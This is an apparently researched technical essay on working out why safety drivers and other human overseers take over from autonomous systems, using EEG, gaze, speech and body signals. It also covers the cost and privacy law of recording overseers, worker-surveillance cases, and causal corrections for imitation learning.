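If a classifier is 80 per cent accurate and errors occur about 5 per cent of the time, only about 17 per cent of its detections are real errors. This problem is easy to miss in the laboratory, where errors are more common. In most of the 13 studies that Achanccaray and colleagues review, the experimenters staged errors on 20 to 35 per cent of trials. At those rates, 50 to 68 per cent of the same classifier's detections would be real, so a published accuracy doesn't reveal the difference. The average accuracies in the review, all from laboratories, ranged from 54 to 87.2 per cent.

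Detection is harder with a car on the road because the classifier often has no clear moment to examine. Salazar-Gomez and colleagues' switch marked the start of each movement, but nothing marks the moment when a car fails to slow down. *Decoding Error-Related Potentials under Multisensory Feedback with Varying Congruency* (2026) aligns the EEG with the moment when participants pressed a button to report an error. That works for takeovers, which have an onset, but not for reactions that lead to no input. To find those reactions, the classifier has to check the recording continuously. If it checks once a second and the car makes one error an hour, it will raise about 720 false alarms per error.

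The detections can help a person choose which steps to review. In the example with 1,000 steps, a person who reviews only the 230 detections will find 40 of the 50 errors. Some of these will be near-interventions, in which the overseer noticed the error but gave no input. Without this review, a training method that treats every step without an intervention as approved would count them as good behaviour.

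Reactions without an intervention can be tested directly in passengers. *EEG-Driven Decoding Framework for Passenger Hazard Perception in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2026) reports a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.850 for identifying danger from the EEG of individual passengers, and 0.953 for predicting risk. If sensitivity and specificity were both 0.85 and danger were present 5 per cent of the time, 23 per cent of detections would be real. The system still needs more realistic tests in live use.

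### Heart, skin, pupils and face

Other body signals are easier to record, but most are slower and all respond to many things besides errors. The delays below are approximate.

| Signal | Delay after the event | What else changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Pupil size | Starts within about half a second and peaks after one or two | Light, mental effort |
| Skin conductance | One to five seconds | Heat, movement, any strong emotion |
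| Heart rate | Several seconds | Breathing, movement, stress |
| Face and gestures | Less than a second to several seconds | Conversation, bright sun, amusement |

Pupils can reveal a reaction that the person never mentions, as Grassi and colleagues reported for swapped photographs. But a driver's pupils also widen in a tunnel whether or not the car makes a mistake there, so an analyst needs a light sensor near the driver's face. Skin conductance and heart rate are better suited to showing that a whole stretch of driving was stressful. A pulse that rises four seconds after a takeover may be a response to the takeover itself rather than to whatever prompted it. Achanccaray and colleagues list detecting stress and recognising emotion among the established uses of body signals, but the error detectors in the studies they review all use EEG.

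Santaniello and colleagues describe one learning system that used facial expressions and gestures to update a policy in real time, and another that treated "happy" and "sad" expressions as positive and negative rewards. Some of these methods require people to adjust their expressions on purpose, which makes the expression a deliberate input instead of a natural reaction. Inferring an employee's emotions from their face also raises legal problems.

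Reactions outside the laboratory can last much longer than a single expression. *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026) describes people's responses to a coffee-making robot. One person leaned in when the robot failed to pick up a capsule, but looked shocked and gestured only later, when it delivered plain water. An analyst who looked only at the moments just before the shocked expression would have found the water but missed the original mistake.

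People also volunteered spoken information about 58 per cent of the robot's errors. In about two-thirds of their 135 sentences about errors, they said more than that an error had occurred. Recording speech may therefore help explain more than using a camera to classify facial expressions.

### Narrowing the search

A brain signal is most useful as a time stamp for other recordings. If an error-related potential peaks 250 to 500 milliseconds after the driver notices an error, the analyst can use the peak to estimate when the driver noticed, to within about a quarter of a second. The analyst can then search the gaze and video recordings just around that moment, instead of the full three seconds before the takeover.

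In the example of the 200 takeovers, 70 had a side glance in those three seconds, and 40 of those 70 (57 per cent) had a hidden cue. Suppose a time stamp narrows the window to one second, and 36 of the 40 glances fall inside it. If ordinary side glances come at a steady rate, about 11 of the 150 takeovers without a hidden cue will also have one in that second. The probability of a hidden cue after a side glance then rises to 36 / (36 + 11), or 77 per cent.

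A window this short can also miss the cue. The error-related potential occurs after the driver perceives that the car has done something wrong, which may be well after the driver saw the hazard. A driver could notice a cyclist in the mirror, wait for the car to slow, and react two seconds later when it doesn't. If the short window contains no plausible cue, the analyst should go back to the full three seconds.

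## Cost, privacy and the monitoring of overseers

The cost of recording an overseer's gaze, speech and body signals is fairly easy to estimate, but it is harder to judge what the recordings reveal about the person and whether overseers still intervene for the same reasons when they know someone may examine the recordings.

### A budget for 200 takeovers

Pupil Labs' product page, *Neon*, lists its glasses from €6,250, or €5,515 for academic buyers. They have eye cameras, a camera facing the scene and two microphones, so one device can record both gaze and speech. Equipping drivers who need vision correction costs more. In 2024, Pupil Labs' *Shop Neon* listed a frame with interchangeable lenses at €2,000, and the lenses only covered prescriptions from −3 to +3. The company says the glasses need no calibration, but a team should still have the driver look at each mirror before setting off,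 to check accuracy at large angles.

Suppose the 200 takeovers of the invented test car come from 50 drives of two hours each, and everyone's time costs €40 an hour. The figures below are assumptions, except for the price of the glasses.

| Item | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Glasses | One pair | €6,250 |
| Fitting and checking | 50 drives × 10 minutes | €333 |
| Driver's spoken account | 200 takeovers × 2 minutes | €267 |
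| Assigning glances to areas | 200 takeovers and 200 comparison stretches × 10 minutes | €2,667 |
| Cause labels | 200 takeovers × 4 labellers × 5 minutes | €2,667 |
| Settling disagreements | 60 labels × 5 minutes | €200 |

The total is about €12,400, or €62 per takeover. The team can reuse the glasses, so the next 200 takeovers would cost about half as much.

Some of the other methods are expensive mainly because of the time they take. Half-hour interviews about all 200 takeovers would cost €8,000 for the driver's and the interviewer's time. Repeating Iturrate and colleagues' 25-minute EEG calibration before all 50 drives would add €833, not including the price of the EEG cap.

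Lost data also raises the cost of each usable takeover. If a dashboard tracker lost data at the average rate Shabani and Farhani measured, about 17 of the 200 takeovers would have no gaze data at the onset. These would probably include many in which the driver looked over a shoulder.

The glasses record 100 hours. The labellers look at the three seconds before each takeover and three seconds from each comparison stretch, a total of 20 minutes, or about 0.3 per cent of the recording. The team pays to analyse only that part, but the rest still contains information about the driver.

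### What gaze and speech reveal

Software can identify people by how their eyes move. Many trackers also film the iris, which can identify someone by itself. Researchers have linked gaze and pupil size to tiredness, alcohol, drug use and mind wandering, and to conditions such as Parkinson's disease, multiple sclerosis and depression. *From Gaze to Data* (2025) raises similar privacy concerns about giving gaze data to generative AI models. Much of the evidence for these links comes from controlled tasks, so gaze data from an ordinary drive may not be enough to diagnose anyone. Signs of tiredness or wandering attention are the more immediate risk for a safety driver, because an employer could act on them.

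What people look at can also reveal their interests. *Privacy-Aware Eye Tracking Using Differential Privacy* (2018) reports that people were willing to share eye-tracking data to detect disease or monitor stress, but refused services that used it to identify their interests. Most disliked the idea of a service inferring their identity, gender, sexual preference or race. Yet most agreed to share the data in almost every form, including raw eye movements, which offer no protection against such inferences. A signed consent form is therefore weak evidence that a driver understood what the recording could reveal.

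A driver's voice can identify them too, and may reveal an accent, an illness or a mood. The microphone also picks up passengers and telephone calls. Steil, Koelle and colleagues (2018) point out in *PrivacEye* that the scene camera, which shows what the wearer is looking at, threatens the privacy of bystanders as well as the wearer. Passengers and pedestrians have usually not agreed to be recorded.

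Removing names doesn't solve the privacy problem. *Differential Privacy for Eye-Tracking Data* (2019) describes how someone who has the data of everyone in a group except one person can work out that person's data from the group's average. For example, if five drivers' side glances last 0.8 seconds on average and four of the drivers' averages add up to 2.8 seconds, the fifth driver's average must be 1.2 seconds. In a small team, this calculation may not even be needed, because the shift roster shows who was driving.

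### The European rules

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any recording that can be linked to a driver. It gives extra protection to health data and to biometric data used to identify a person. Gaze data used only to find a cue may fall outside these categories, but using it to look for signs of illness would bring it under the stricter rules. The GDPR also requires an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights. Continuous recording of employees' eyes and voices very probably requires one.

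Consent is a weak legal basis at work because it must be freely given, and a driver may not feel able to refuse. An employer would more often have to show a legitimate interest that outweighs the effect on the driver. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* describes a 2022 case in which the Hungarian data protection authority ordered Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in voice recordings. The authority called for a separate balancing of interests for employees because of their subordinate position. It treated the recordings as ordinary personal data, so a company can break the law without using specially protected data.

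The EU AI Act also bans AI systems that infer emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (February 2025 version) limit the ban to inferences from biometric data. They count eye tracking, voice, heartbeat and EEG as sources of such data, and cars as possible workplaces. The table applies the guidelines to the signals from a safety driver.

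| Use of the recording | Probable position under the ban |
|---|---|
| Logging which mirror the driver looked at | Outside it, because the software infers no emotion |
| Warning a tired driver | Outside it, because fatigue is a physical state |
| Searching a transcript for the cause the driver named | Outside it, because text is not biometric data |
| Inferring alarm from voice, pulse or pupils | Banned, unless the safety exception applies |
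| Detecting surprise from EEG | Probably the same, because the Act lists surprise as an emotion |
| Predicting from EEG that the driver is about to brake | Disputed |

The last row depends on whether the ban covers intentions. The Commission says in its guidelines that it does, and the law firm Freshfields reads them the same way. But the Future of Privacy Forum considers the question open, because the article and the recital that explains it mention only emotions. The guidelines don't bind the courts, so a company that wants to predict braking from brain signals can't be sure whether the ban applies. The error-related potential is also hard to classify, since noticing an error is not obviously an emotion or an intention.

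Attention is another unclear case. The Commission allows a school to track where students look during an online exam, but not to use emotion recognition to infer their interest and attention. By analogy, a log entry such as "left mirror, 0.6 seconds" is probably allowed, while a score for how attentive the driver was may not be.

The safety exception covers only the protection of life and health, and an employer must first consider less intrusive ways to achieve the same result. The European Commission accepts that measuring stress or lack of concentration may be justified when someone operates dangerous machines, which could plausibly include supervising a test car. But the employer may not use the data for any other purpose. On this reading, a company that monitors drivers for signs of alarm to prevent crashes can't later train the car on the same data.

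Emotion recognition that the ban doesn't cover still counts as high-risk under the Act, as do AI systems that employers use to monitor and evaluate how people work. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved the date when duties for these systems begin to 2 December 2027, but the ban on inferring emotions already applies.

### Rules in Illinois and the United Kingdom

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to give written notice and obtain a written release before collecting an iris scan, a voiceprint or a scan of face geometry. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. In *Karling v. Samsara* (2022), a lorry driver alleged that a dashboard camera had scanned his face, and a federal court allowed his claim against the camera's maker to proceed. The Act doesn't list gaze direction, so the legal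 risk depends on what else the eye tracker extracts from its images of the driver.

The Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, published guidance on monitoring workers in 2023. The regulator warns that workers' consent is usually an unsuitable basis for monitoring because employers hold power over them, and it expects employers to choose the least intrusive way to achieve their aim.

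### Companies that record staff to train AI

In April 2026, Meta told its American employees that it would record their work on computers to train AI agents. *Meta's Worker Surveillance Tests EU Rules on AI and Labor* (Carolan, 2026) reports that the software would log every mouse movement, click and keystroke and take periodic screenshots. Staff in Europe were exempt. According to Fox News' *Meta tracks workers to train AI agents*, Meta said that managers would not have access to the data and that it would not be used in performance reviews.

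Employees could not opt out at first, and more than 1,500 signed a petition against the programme. Entrepreneur's *Meta Moves Forward With Its Controversial Plan to Track Employees* reports that Meta then let them pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption. The petition eventually had more than 1,800 signatures.

NDTV's *Meta Was Collecting Employee Data To Train Its AI* reports that an engineer discovered in late June that people across the company could open the recordings, which reportedly included private conversations. Meta switched the programme off within hours. In mid-September, Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) still described it as suspended. Meta's promise depended on access controls that didn't work, and a promise to safety drivers would depend on the same kind of controls.

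Factory workers in India have had less power to object. In The Indian Express' *‘I’m working in my own grave’*, a technician in Nagpur says he had to wear a head camera for his whole shift, except during lunch and bathroom breaks. Managers said only that the exercise would "improve operations". In NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026), a packer in Karur learns from the reporter that her recordings are for training robots.

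A Guardian investigation, summarised in Dagens' *Cameras strapped to factory workers' heads*, found that workers in six factories were not paid separately for their recordings. None of the seven technology firms the newspaper interviewed said they had asked workers directly for consent. Pay differs between sites, and Dar's *Why workers helping train AI robots are worried about losing their jobs* cites reports of 250 to 350 rupees an hour for some workers. Dagens also reports that, according to records reviewed by the news site Scroll.in, some of the videos were used in productivity reports that ranked workers and estimated their idle time. Safety drivers have most reason to fear this kind of reuse, because a recording of their gaze would show every moment when they looked away from the road.

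Labour groups have begun to respond to such monitoring. *Are You Sure You're Not Being Surveilled At Work?* (Lansing, 2026) describes a report by a coalition of research and labour organisations in California that lists eye movement and voice among the data employers collect. California has also recently passed four laws on automation at work.

### How recording changes the overseer

A sewing worker near Delhi told The Guardian that conversation grew quieter after the head cameras arrived and people became more aware of their pauses and mistakes. A safety driver who reacted the same way would make fewer remarks in a think-aloud recording.

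Monitoring can also push people to do well on whatever the employer measures. *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (Bussewitz, 2026) reports that managers tracked the number and length of a pharmacist's appointments and then told her to spend less time with patients, many of whom needed an interpreter. *AI Is Turbocharging Bosses’ Efforts to Spy on Their Workers* (Arria, 2026) describes monitored UPS drivers who sped and misdelivered parcels to meet their quotas. These are individual accounts, so they don't show how often this happens.

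A simple model shows how fear of blame could change a driver's interventions. Let c(f) be the cost to the driver of a needless takeover, c(m) the cost of failing to prevent an accident, and p the driver's estimate of the probability of an accident without a takeover. Taking over is worthwhile if

p > c(f) / (c(f) + c(m))

Suppose c(f) is 1 and c(m) is 9, so the driver takes over when p exceeds 10 per cent. If a manager questions every needless takeover and this raises c(f) to 3, the threshold rises to 25 per cent and the driver waits longer. If the manager instead looks for hazards that the driver missed, and this raises c(m) to 19 while c(f) stays at 1, the threshold falls to 5 per cent and the log records more cautious takeovers.

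The road is the same in both cases, and only the prospect of a review has changed. The review is therefore itself a hidden cue, and it can also distort the reasons drivers give afterwards.

Drivers who know about the eye tracker may also check their mirrors more often to look careful. If the number of takeovers preceded by a side glance rose from 30 to 45 among the 150 without a hidden cue, and stayed at 40 among those with one, the probability that a takeover preceded by a side glance had a hidden cue would fall from 57 to 47 per cent.

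A team can look for such effects by comparing takeover rates on drives with and without the eye tracker and microphones, since the car logs interventions either way. Small changes will be hard to detect, because with about 200 takeovers in each condition, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to 40.

### Protection and its price in accuracy

**Keeping short clips.** The device can continuously overwrite its recording and save only the 30 seconds before each takeover and the five seconds after it. If it also saved an equal number of comparison clips of the same length, the team would keep just under four of the 100 hours. The team would lose most recordings of the driver noticing a problem but not intervening. The device would also have to pick comparison clips during the drive, before the team knows which takeovers it needs to match, so the baseline would be less precise.

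Software in the car can convert gaze into areas such as "left mirror" and speech into text, so that no video or audio leaves the vehicle. The team then has to accept the software's errors, because nobody can check its output against the original. Uploading the recordings can also be more convenient. Pupil Labs, for example, offers automatic uploads to its cloud service, which also runs some of its analysis tools.

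**Deleting the raw data after labelling** leaves the team with labels of where overseers looked, which are enough to count side glances but not to build the gaze masks that some training methods use. Deletion also makes errors permanent. Kotseruba and Tsotsos could correct the timing of the DR(eye)VE recordings only because the original videos still existed. A reasonable compromise is to delete the data on a fixed date, after the team has checked the clocks and measured how well the labellers agree.

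**Managers should not use the recordings in performance reviews.** This restriction does not reduce accuracy and may improve it, because drivers have less reason to change their behaviour. Someone outside the drivers' line of management should hold the recordings, and the system should log every access. Managers can still investigate crashes under a separate procedure that the drivers know about in advance.

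To protect bystanders, Steil and colleagues developed software that detects privacy-sensitive situations and closes a shutter over the scene camera. While the shutter is closed, the camera can't record what the driver is looking at. In a test car, muting passengers and blurring faces after labelling would preserve more of the evidence.

**Add noise.** Differential privacy limits how much a published result can depend on any one person. If D and D′ are two datasets that differ only in one driver's data, a method M that adds random noise must satisfy

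P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S)

for every set S of possible results. A smaller ε gives more privacy and requires more noise.

Differential privacy suits statistics about a large fleet much better than those about a small test team. Suppose five drivers contribute 40 takeovers each, and 70 of the 200 follow a side glance. Removing one driver could change that count by up to 40, so with ε = 1 the standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 57. The published figure could easily be 13 or 127. With 500 drivers and the same rate of side glances, the count would be about 7,000 and the same noise would hardly matter.

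Differential privacy is also poorly suited to explaining a single takeover. One way to protect each record is to report the true answer to "was there a side glance?" 73 per cent of the time and the opposite answer otherwise, which corresponds to ε = 1 for that answer. A reported side glance would then raise the probability of a hidden cue from 25 per cent to only 37 per cent, compared with 57 per cent without the noise.

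Published results look more favourable because they concern other tasks. *Eye-tracked Virtual Reality* (2023), a survey, describes a method called k-anonymity that makes each record indistinguishable from those of at least k − 1 other people. With this method, software could identify people from their gaze no better than chance, but could still recognise reasonably well what type of document someone was reading. In another study, adding noise to streamed gaze data made identification much harder and barely affected predictions of where people would look. But neither task requires knowing exactly where a particular person looked in the second before braking. In a team of five drivers, k can't exceed five, so even perfect k-anonymity would leave a one-in-five chance of guessing who was driving.

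## Combining the signals to decide what a takeover was about

A team that has the recordings still has to decide what prompted each takeover. The gaze record, the driver's words and the cause label can disagree, and each is sometimes wrong. The team needs a fixed procedure for using them and a way to calculate how much they change the odds that a hidden cue prompted the takeover.

### A procedure for one takeover

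1. Date the intervention onset from the first physical input of any kind. Apart from the driver's account, set aside everything recorded after it.
2. List the candidates in the learner's input. Someone who hasn't seen the gaze data or heard the driver goes through the last three seconds of the learner's own recording and writes down everything that could have prompted a takeover, including things the car failed to do.
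3. Check whether the gaze record, the driver's words or the cause label points to something outside that input.
4. If one of them does, look for the thing itself in the side video, the sound or the motion data. A driver can say "bike" when there was no bike.
5. Classify the cue. It counts as visible if the probability that it was hidden is below 10 per cent, hidden if the probability is above 90 per cent, and undetermined in between.

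The two thresholds are a choice. A team that would rather lose examples than train on a wrong cause should lower the first one.

For one of the invented test car's takeovers, the result might be:

| Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|
| Onset | Brake pedal moves 0.3 s before the automation switches off |
| Candidates in the forward image | Pedestrian on the kerb, van slowing ahead |
| Gaze | Left mirror, 1.2 s before the onset |
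| Driver's account | "Bike, coming up on the left" |
| Label from the pair who saw only the forward video | Pedestrian |
| Label from the pair who saw everything | Cyclist, left |
| Side video | Cyclist level with the rear door 1 s before the onset |

This is a hidden cue. The second pair's label adds little evidence that the takeover was about the cyclist, because they had the driver's account. The first pair's label is weak evidence against it, because their video didn't show the cyclist.

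### Working out the odds

Many takeovers have no side video that settles the matter, so the decision depends on the glance and the words. The simplest way to combine them is with odds. Of the 200 takeovers, 50 had a hidden cue and 150 didn't, so the odds of a hidden cue start at 1 to 3. Each signal then multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how often the signal occurs with a hidden cue divided by how often it occurs without one:

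odds after = odds before × ratio for the glance × ratio for the words

A side glance comes before 80 per cent of the hidden-cue takeovers and 20 per cent of the others, a ratio of 4. Suppose that the driver, when asked afterwards, names something outside the camera's view in 30 of the 50 hidden-cue takeovers (60 per cent) and, mistakenly, in 6 of the other 150 (4 per cent), a ratio of 15. When a signal is absent, the ratio is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 for the side glance and 0.4 / 0.96 = 0.42 for the driver's words.

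| Side glance | Names something outside the view | Odds of a hidden cue | Probability | Takeovers expected | Of these, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1/3 × 4 × 15 = 20 | 95% | 25 | 24 |
| Yes | No | 1/3 × 4 × 0.42 = 0.56 | 36% | 45 | 16 |
| No | Yes | 1/3 × 0.25 × 15 = 1.25 | 56% | 11 | 6 |
| No | No | 1/3 × 0.25 × 0.42 = 0.03 | 3% | 119 | 4 |

With the thresholds above, the team would class 25 takeovers as hidden, 119 as visible and 56 as undetermined. It would correctly identify about half of the hidden cues and wrongly class 4 others as visible.

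If the tracker lost the driver's eyes, the ratio for gaze is 1, and the words alone raise the probability to 83 per cent instead of 56.

### When the driver's reason comes from the glance

Multiplying the two ratios is correct only if the signals are independent once the type of cue is known. They aren't independent if drivers work out their reasons by remembering where they looked. A driver might check the left mirror out of habit, brake for a pedestrian, and later recall the mirror and say, "Something on the left."

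The calculation then needs a different ratio for the words, one that counts only takeovers with a side glance:

P(words | hidden, glance) / P(words | visible, glance)

If the driver names something outside the view only after a side glance, all 30 correct reasons fall among the 40 hidden-cue takeovers with a glance, and all 6 mistaken ones fall among the 30 other takeovers with a glance. The ratio is then 0.75 / 0.20 = 3.75 instead of 15. Of the 36 takeovers with both signals, 30 (83 per cent) involve a hidden cue, which is the same figure the words alone gave, so the glance adds nothing.

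Alternatively, only the mistaken reasons may come from remembered glances, and drivers who did react to a hidden cue may name it whether or not they looked at it.

| Signals | Independent | All such reasons follow a glance | Only mistaken reasons do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 95% | 83% | 80% |
| Glance only | 36% | 29% | 40% |
| Words only | 56% | Never happens | 100% |
| Neither | 3% | 8% | 3% |

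In the last column, a side glance makes the driver's words less convincing, because the glance could have led the driver to a mistaken reason. In both dependent cases, two signals that agree no longer reach the 90 per cent threshold. A team that assumed independence would be too confident in classing those takeovers as hidden.

Finding the cyclist on the side camera's video is stronger evidence than a second statement from the driver, because the video doesn't depend on the driver's memory.

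### Planting cues to measure the rates

All of these rates are invented. To measure the real rates, researchers can plant known causes, some inside the learner's view and some outside it, without telling the overseer what will happen or when. In a simulator, a pedestrian might step in front of the car on one drive, and a cyclist might appear only in the side window on another. The researchers then count how often each type of cause leads to a side glance, to words that name it, to both or to neither. They need to count these combinations because the totals alone don't show whether the signals are independent.

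Some drives should pass the same spot with no cue planted there. If drivers take over on 60 per cent of passes with a planted cue and on 3 per cent of identical passes without one, about one in twenty of the takeovers that seem to be caused by the cue would have happened without it.

Airports already do something similar. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes systems that add pre-recorded X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to images of passengers' bags, because real threats are too rare to keep screeners practised. Many countries require this, and it is also used to identify screeners who miss too many threats. Like the gorilla in the CT scans, these images are planted cues, and they are a useful precedent because they appear during ordinary work.

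*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) describes a test-track experiment with planted cues, in which 106 people supervised a highly reliable automated car for 30 minutes. The car ahead then moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Of 76 drivers, 21 crashed while looking at the object. An intervention log would include only the drivers who acted in time, whereas planted cues can also show how often a cause leads to no takeover. But both objects were straight ahead, so the experiment doesn't show how drivers respond to hidden cues.

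Rare mistakes take the most data to measure. If drivers give a mistaken reason after 6 of 150 planted visible cues, the true rate could plausibly be between 1.5 and 8.5 per cent. The ratio for the words could then be anywhere from 7 to 40, and the probability after both signals anywhere from 90 to 98 per cent. Even if a pilot with 30 visible cues produced no mistaken reasons, the true rate could still be almost 10 per cent. The cues should also be spread over many drivers, since 200 cues shown to one driver measure only that driver's habits.

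At one event per half-hour drive, as on the test track, 200 planted cues would take 100 hours. Placing them closer together saves time, but drivers who expect an event every few minutes will glance to the side more often. Riz à Porta and colleagues also note that the added threats sometimes look unrealistic, which could make the method less effective. If simulated cyclists appear only just before a conflict, drivers can tell that one is coming, so harmless cyclists should pass the car too.

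For safety, planted hazards should be used in a simulator, or on a closed track with soft targets and a second person who can brake. On a public road, even a recorded siren could make the driver brake in front of a lorry. A robot operator is easier to test safely, because researchers can add the cue to the operator's screen while the robot works in an empty room.

### From error rates to a corrected count

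The share of hidden cues in the experiment will differ from the share on the road. If half the planted cues were hidden, a side glance would indicate a hidden cue 80 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent in the invented log. Pearl (2012), in *On Measurement Bias in Causal Inference*, argues that the chance of a signal given its cause transfers more reliably from one setting to another than the chance of a cause given its signal. The team should therefore use only two figures from the experiment: drivers glance to the side before 80 per cent of takeovers prompted by hidden cues and before 20 per cent of other takeovers.

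Those two rates are enough to estimate how many takeovers on the road had a hidden cue. If ε is the share of hidden cues without a glance and δ the share of other takeovers with one, Pearl's correction gives

share hidden = (share with a glance − δ) / (1 − ε − δ)

In the invented log, 70 of 200 takeovers have a side glance, so the estimate is (0.35 − 0.20) / 0.60 = 25 per cent. The starting odds of 1 to 3 can therefore be estimated from the log instead of guessed.

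The same correction works for parts of the log. Suppose 60 of the takeovers happened on streets with a bus lane and 36 of those had a side glance, compared with 34 of the 140 elsewhere. The raw glance counts suggest about the same number of hidden cues in both groups. The correction gives an estimated (36 − 12) / 0.6 = 40 takeovers with hidden cues on the bus-lane streets and (34 − 28) / 0.6 = 10 elsewhere. An engineer could use these estimates to decide where a side camera is needed without classifying individual takeovers.

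The correction depends on the error rates being the same everywhere. If drivers on bus-lane streets make ordinary side glances before 40 per cent of takeovers instead of 20, the estimate for those streets falls from 40 to 30 per cent. The correction also magnifies chance variation. Even when the error rates are known exactly, the range for the overall share from 200 takeovers is about 14 to 36 per cent. If ε and δ add up to 1, the glance carries no information and the formula has no answer. A result below zero or above 100 per cent means the sample is too small or the error rates are wrong for that route.

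### What to do with each class

When a takeover seems to have had a visible cue, the team can use gaze, marked objects or explanations to direct training towards that cue. But a few of these takeovers had a hidden cue (4 of 119 in the example, or 10 of 130 if all the reasons follow a glance). In those cases, training will direct the learner to a pedestrian who had nothing to do with the takeover.

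The most direct way to deal with a hidden cue is to add a sensor. In the driving example from Kumor and colleagues, side cameras made the difference between matching the driver and doing no better than chance. But recordings of old takeovers lack the new sensor's data, so the team has to collect more, and every new input can introduce spurious cues. When Nguyen and colleagues compared sensors in simulation, adding lidar, which measures distance with lasers, to all-round cameras raised the driving score from 43 to 52. A wider camera view doesn't always help, though. With both lidar and radar, all-round cameras scored 54 and cameras covering only 140 degrees scored 57, a difference within the variation between training runs. These scores cover all kinds of driving, so they don't show what a side camera would add for hazards at the side.

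Another option is to limit the overseer to the learner's view, so that the learner can find the cause of every takeover. In Nguyen and colleagues' simulation, the restricted expert program drove about as well as the unrestricted one. Both scored 73 on the longer benchmark, although the restricted program completed 93 per cent of the route and the unrestricted one completed all of it. The restricted program slowed down in the dark and in heavy rain, and left more room at junctions. A person might compensate in the same way, but Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether their approach works with human demonstrators.

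If a safety driver had the same restriction, all 50 hidden-cue takeovers in the invented log would happen late or not at all. If one in ten of them had prevented a collision, the restriction would cause 5 collisions. The new log would also no longer contain the evidence that the car needs a side camera. It is safer to restrict a demonstrator in a simulator, or to have a second overseer with a full view who can stop the car at any time.

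The team can also keep the takeover as a stop signal without imitating it, by counting it in the safety statistics and the list of places where the car needs supervision but leaving the braking out of the behaviour cloning data. This avoids teaching the car to brake at an image of clear road. However, the car learns nothing about cyclists and will depend on the overseer just as much next time. The team must also keep the event out of any reward that penalises the images before a takeover, or the car will still learn the wrong response to clear road.

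Undetermined takeovers can be held out or given less weight. One possible weight is 1 minus the probability of a hidden cue, which gives 0.64 to a takeover with only a side glance and 0.44 to one with only the words. Lower weights reduce the group's influence but don't make it more accurate, since 16 of the 45 takeovers with only a glance had a hidden cue.

Holding out takeovers with a side glance skews the data. Suppose 40 of the 150 visible-cue takeovers happened at junctions, where drivers look both ways, and 20 of those 40 had a side glance, compared with 10 of the other 110. Dropping every takeover with a side glance halves the junction examples but removes only 9 per cent of the rest. Junctions fall from 27 to 17 per cent of the visible-cue data, although they may be where the car most needs practice. DRARL discards unexplained takeovers, which could have a similar effect. The team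 can double the weight of the remaining junction examples, but this works only if they resemble the dropped ones. They may not, since a driver who looked both ways before braking may have faced a more complicated scene.

### Proxy variables in imitation learning

A side glance is what statisticians call a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something nobody recorded. Some imitation learning methods use proxies to correct for hidden causes, which raises the question of whether they could use gaze or speech this way.

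Simply adding a proxy to the learner's input can make its results less like the expert's. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of their motorway example in which the learner could also see whether the car on the left was braking. That car responded to the same hidden tail light, but the weather affected both its braking and how well the driver's choice turned out. A learner that ignored the left-hand car almost exactly matched the distribution of the expert's results, with a difference of 0.002, compared with 0.29 for one that used it.

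Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, found the same problem in longer tasks. In one, a simulated four-legged robot navigates a maze. The expert knows which way the robot is facing, while the learner has only a compass that the wind disturbs. Learners that used every input relied on the compass and failed almost completely when the wind changed. Tagor and colleagues' methods leave the compass out, and reached 90 per cent of the expert's success rate on average across their tasks. These methods need a causal diagram of the situation to determine which inputs to leave out, and somebody would have to draw that diagram for a city street.

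Bo and Ghassami (2026), in *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift*, put proxies to use. In their driving example, the driver brakes according to how slippery the road is, and the log has only rough indications such as wheel slip. Their method estimates what the expert would do if someone set the recorded state to s, whatever the hidden state happened to be:

P(A | do(s)) = P(A | Z, s) · P(W | Z, s)⁻¹ · P(W)

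Here A is the action, W is the noisy measurement and Z is the previous recorded state, which acts as a second proxy. Each term is a table of probabilities, and the middle table must be invertible. This requires both proxies to have at least as many values as the hidden state and to vary enough with it. The measurement must also be unrelated to the recorded states once the hidden state is known.

Gaze doesn't meet that last condition, because drivers look to both sides at a junction whether or not a cyclist is there. Bo and Ghassami's tests also didn't involve human decisions. They used simulations, and real intensive-care records with simulated treatment choices, where their method made fewer errors than behaviour cloning when the measurements changed between training and testing.

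The method's aim is also a problem for takeovers. It picks the action that the expert would choose most often across all the hidden states. On the invented streets with a bus lane, the driver keeps going on 90 of 100 passes, so under this method the learner should keep going too. That minimises disagreement with the driver, but it treats hitting a cyclist as no worse than braking unnecessarily.

*Identifying Causal Effects Using a Single Proxy Variable* (Vollmer, Pfister and Weichwald, 2026) proves that one proxy can be enough to estimate a causal effect, though it doesn't study imitation. The proxy must have known error rates, depend only on the hidden cause and random noise, and have at least as many distinct values as that cause. A yes-or-no record of side glances therefore can't distinguish between a cyclist, an ambulance and no hidden cue, but a record of "left mirror", "rear mirror"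 or "neither" might.

An experiment with planted cues could supply the error rates. According to *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder* (2016), several proxies for the same cause can sometimes reveal the error rates without outside information. The usual methods would let a team skip the experiment only if gaze, speech and a brain signal were independent of one another once the cause is known. Speech and gaze are not independent in this way if the driver pieced together the stated reason from a remembered glance.
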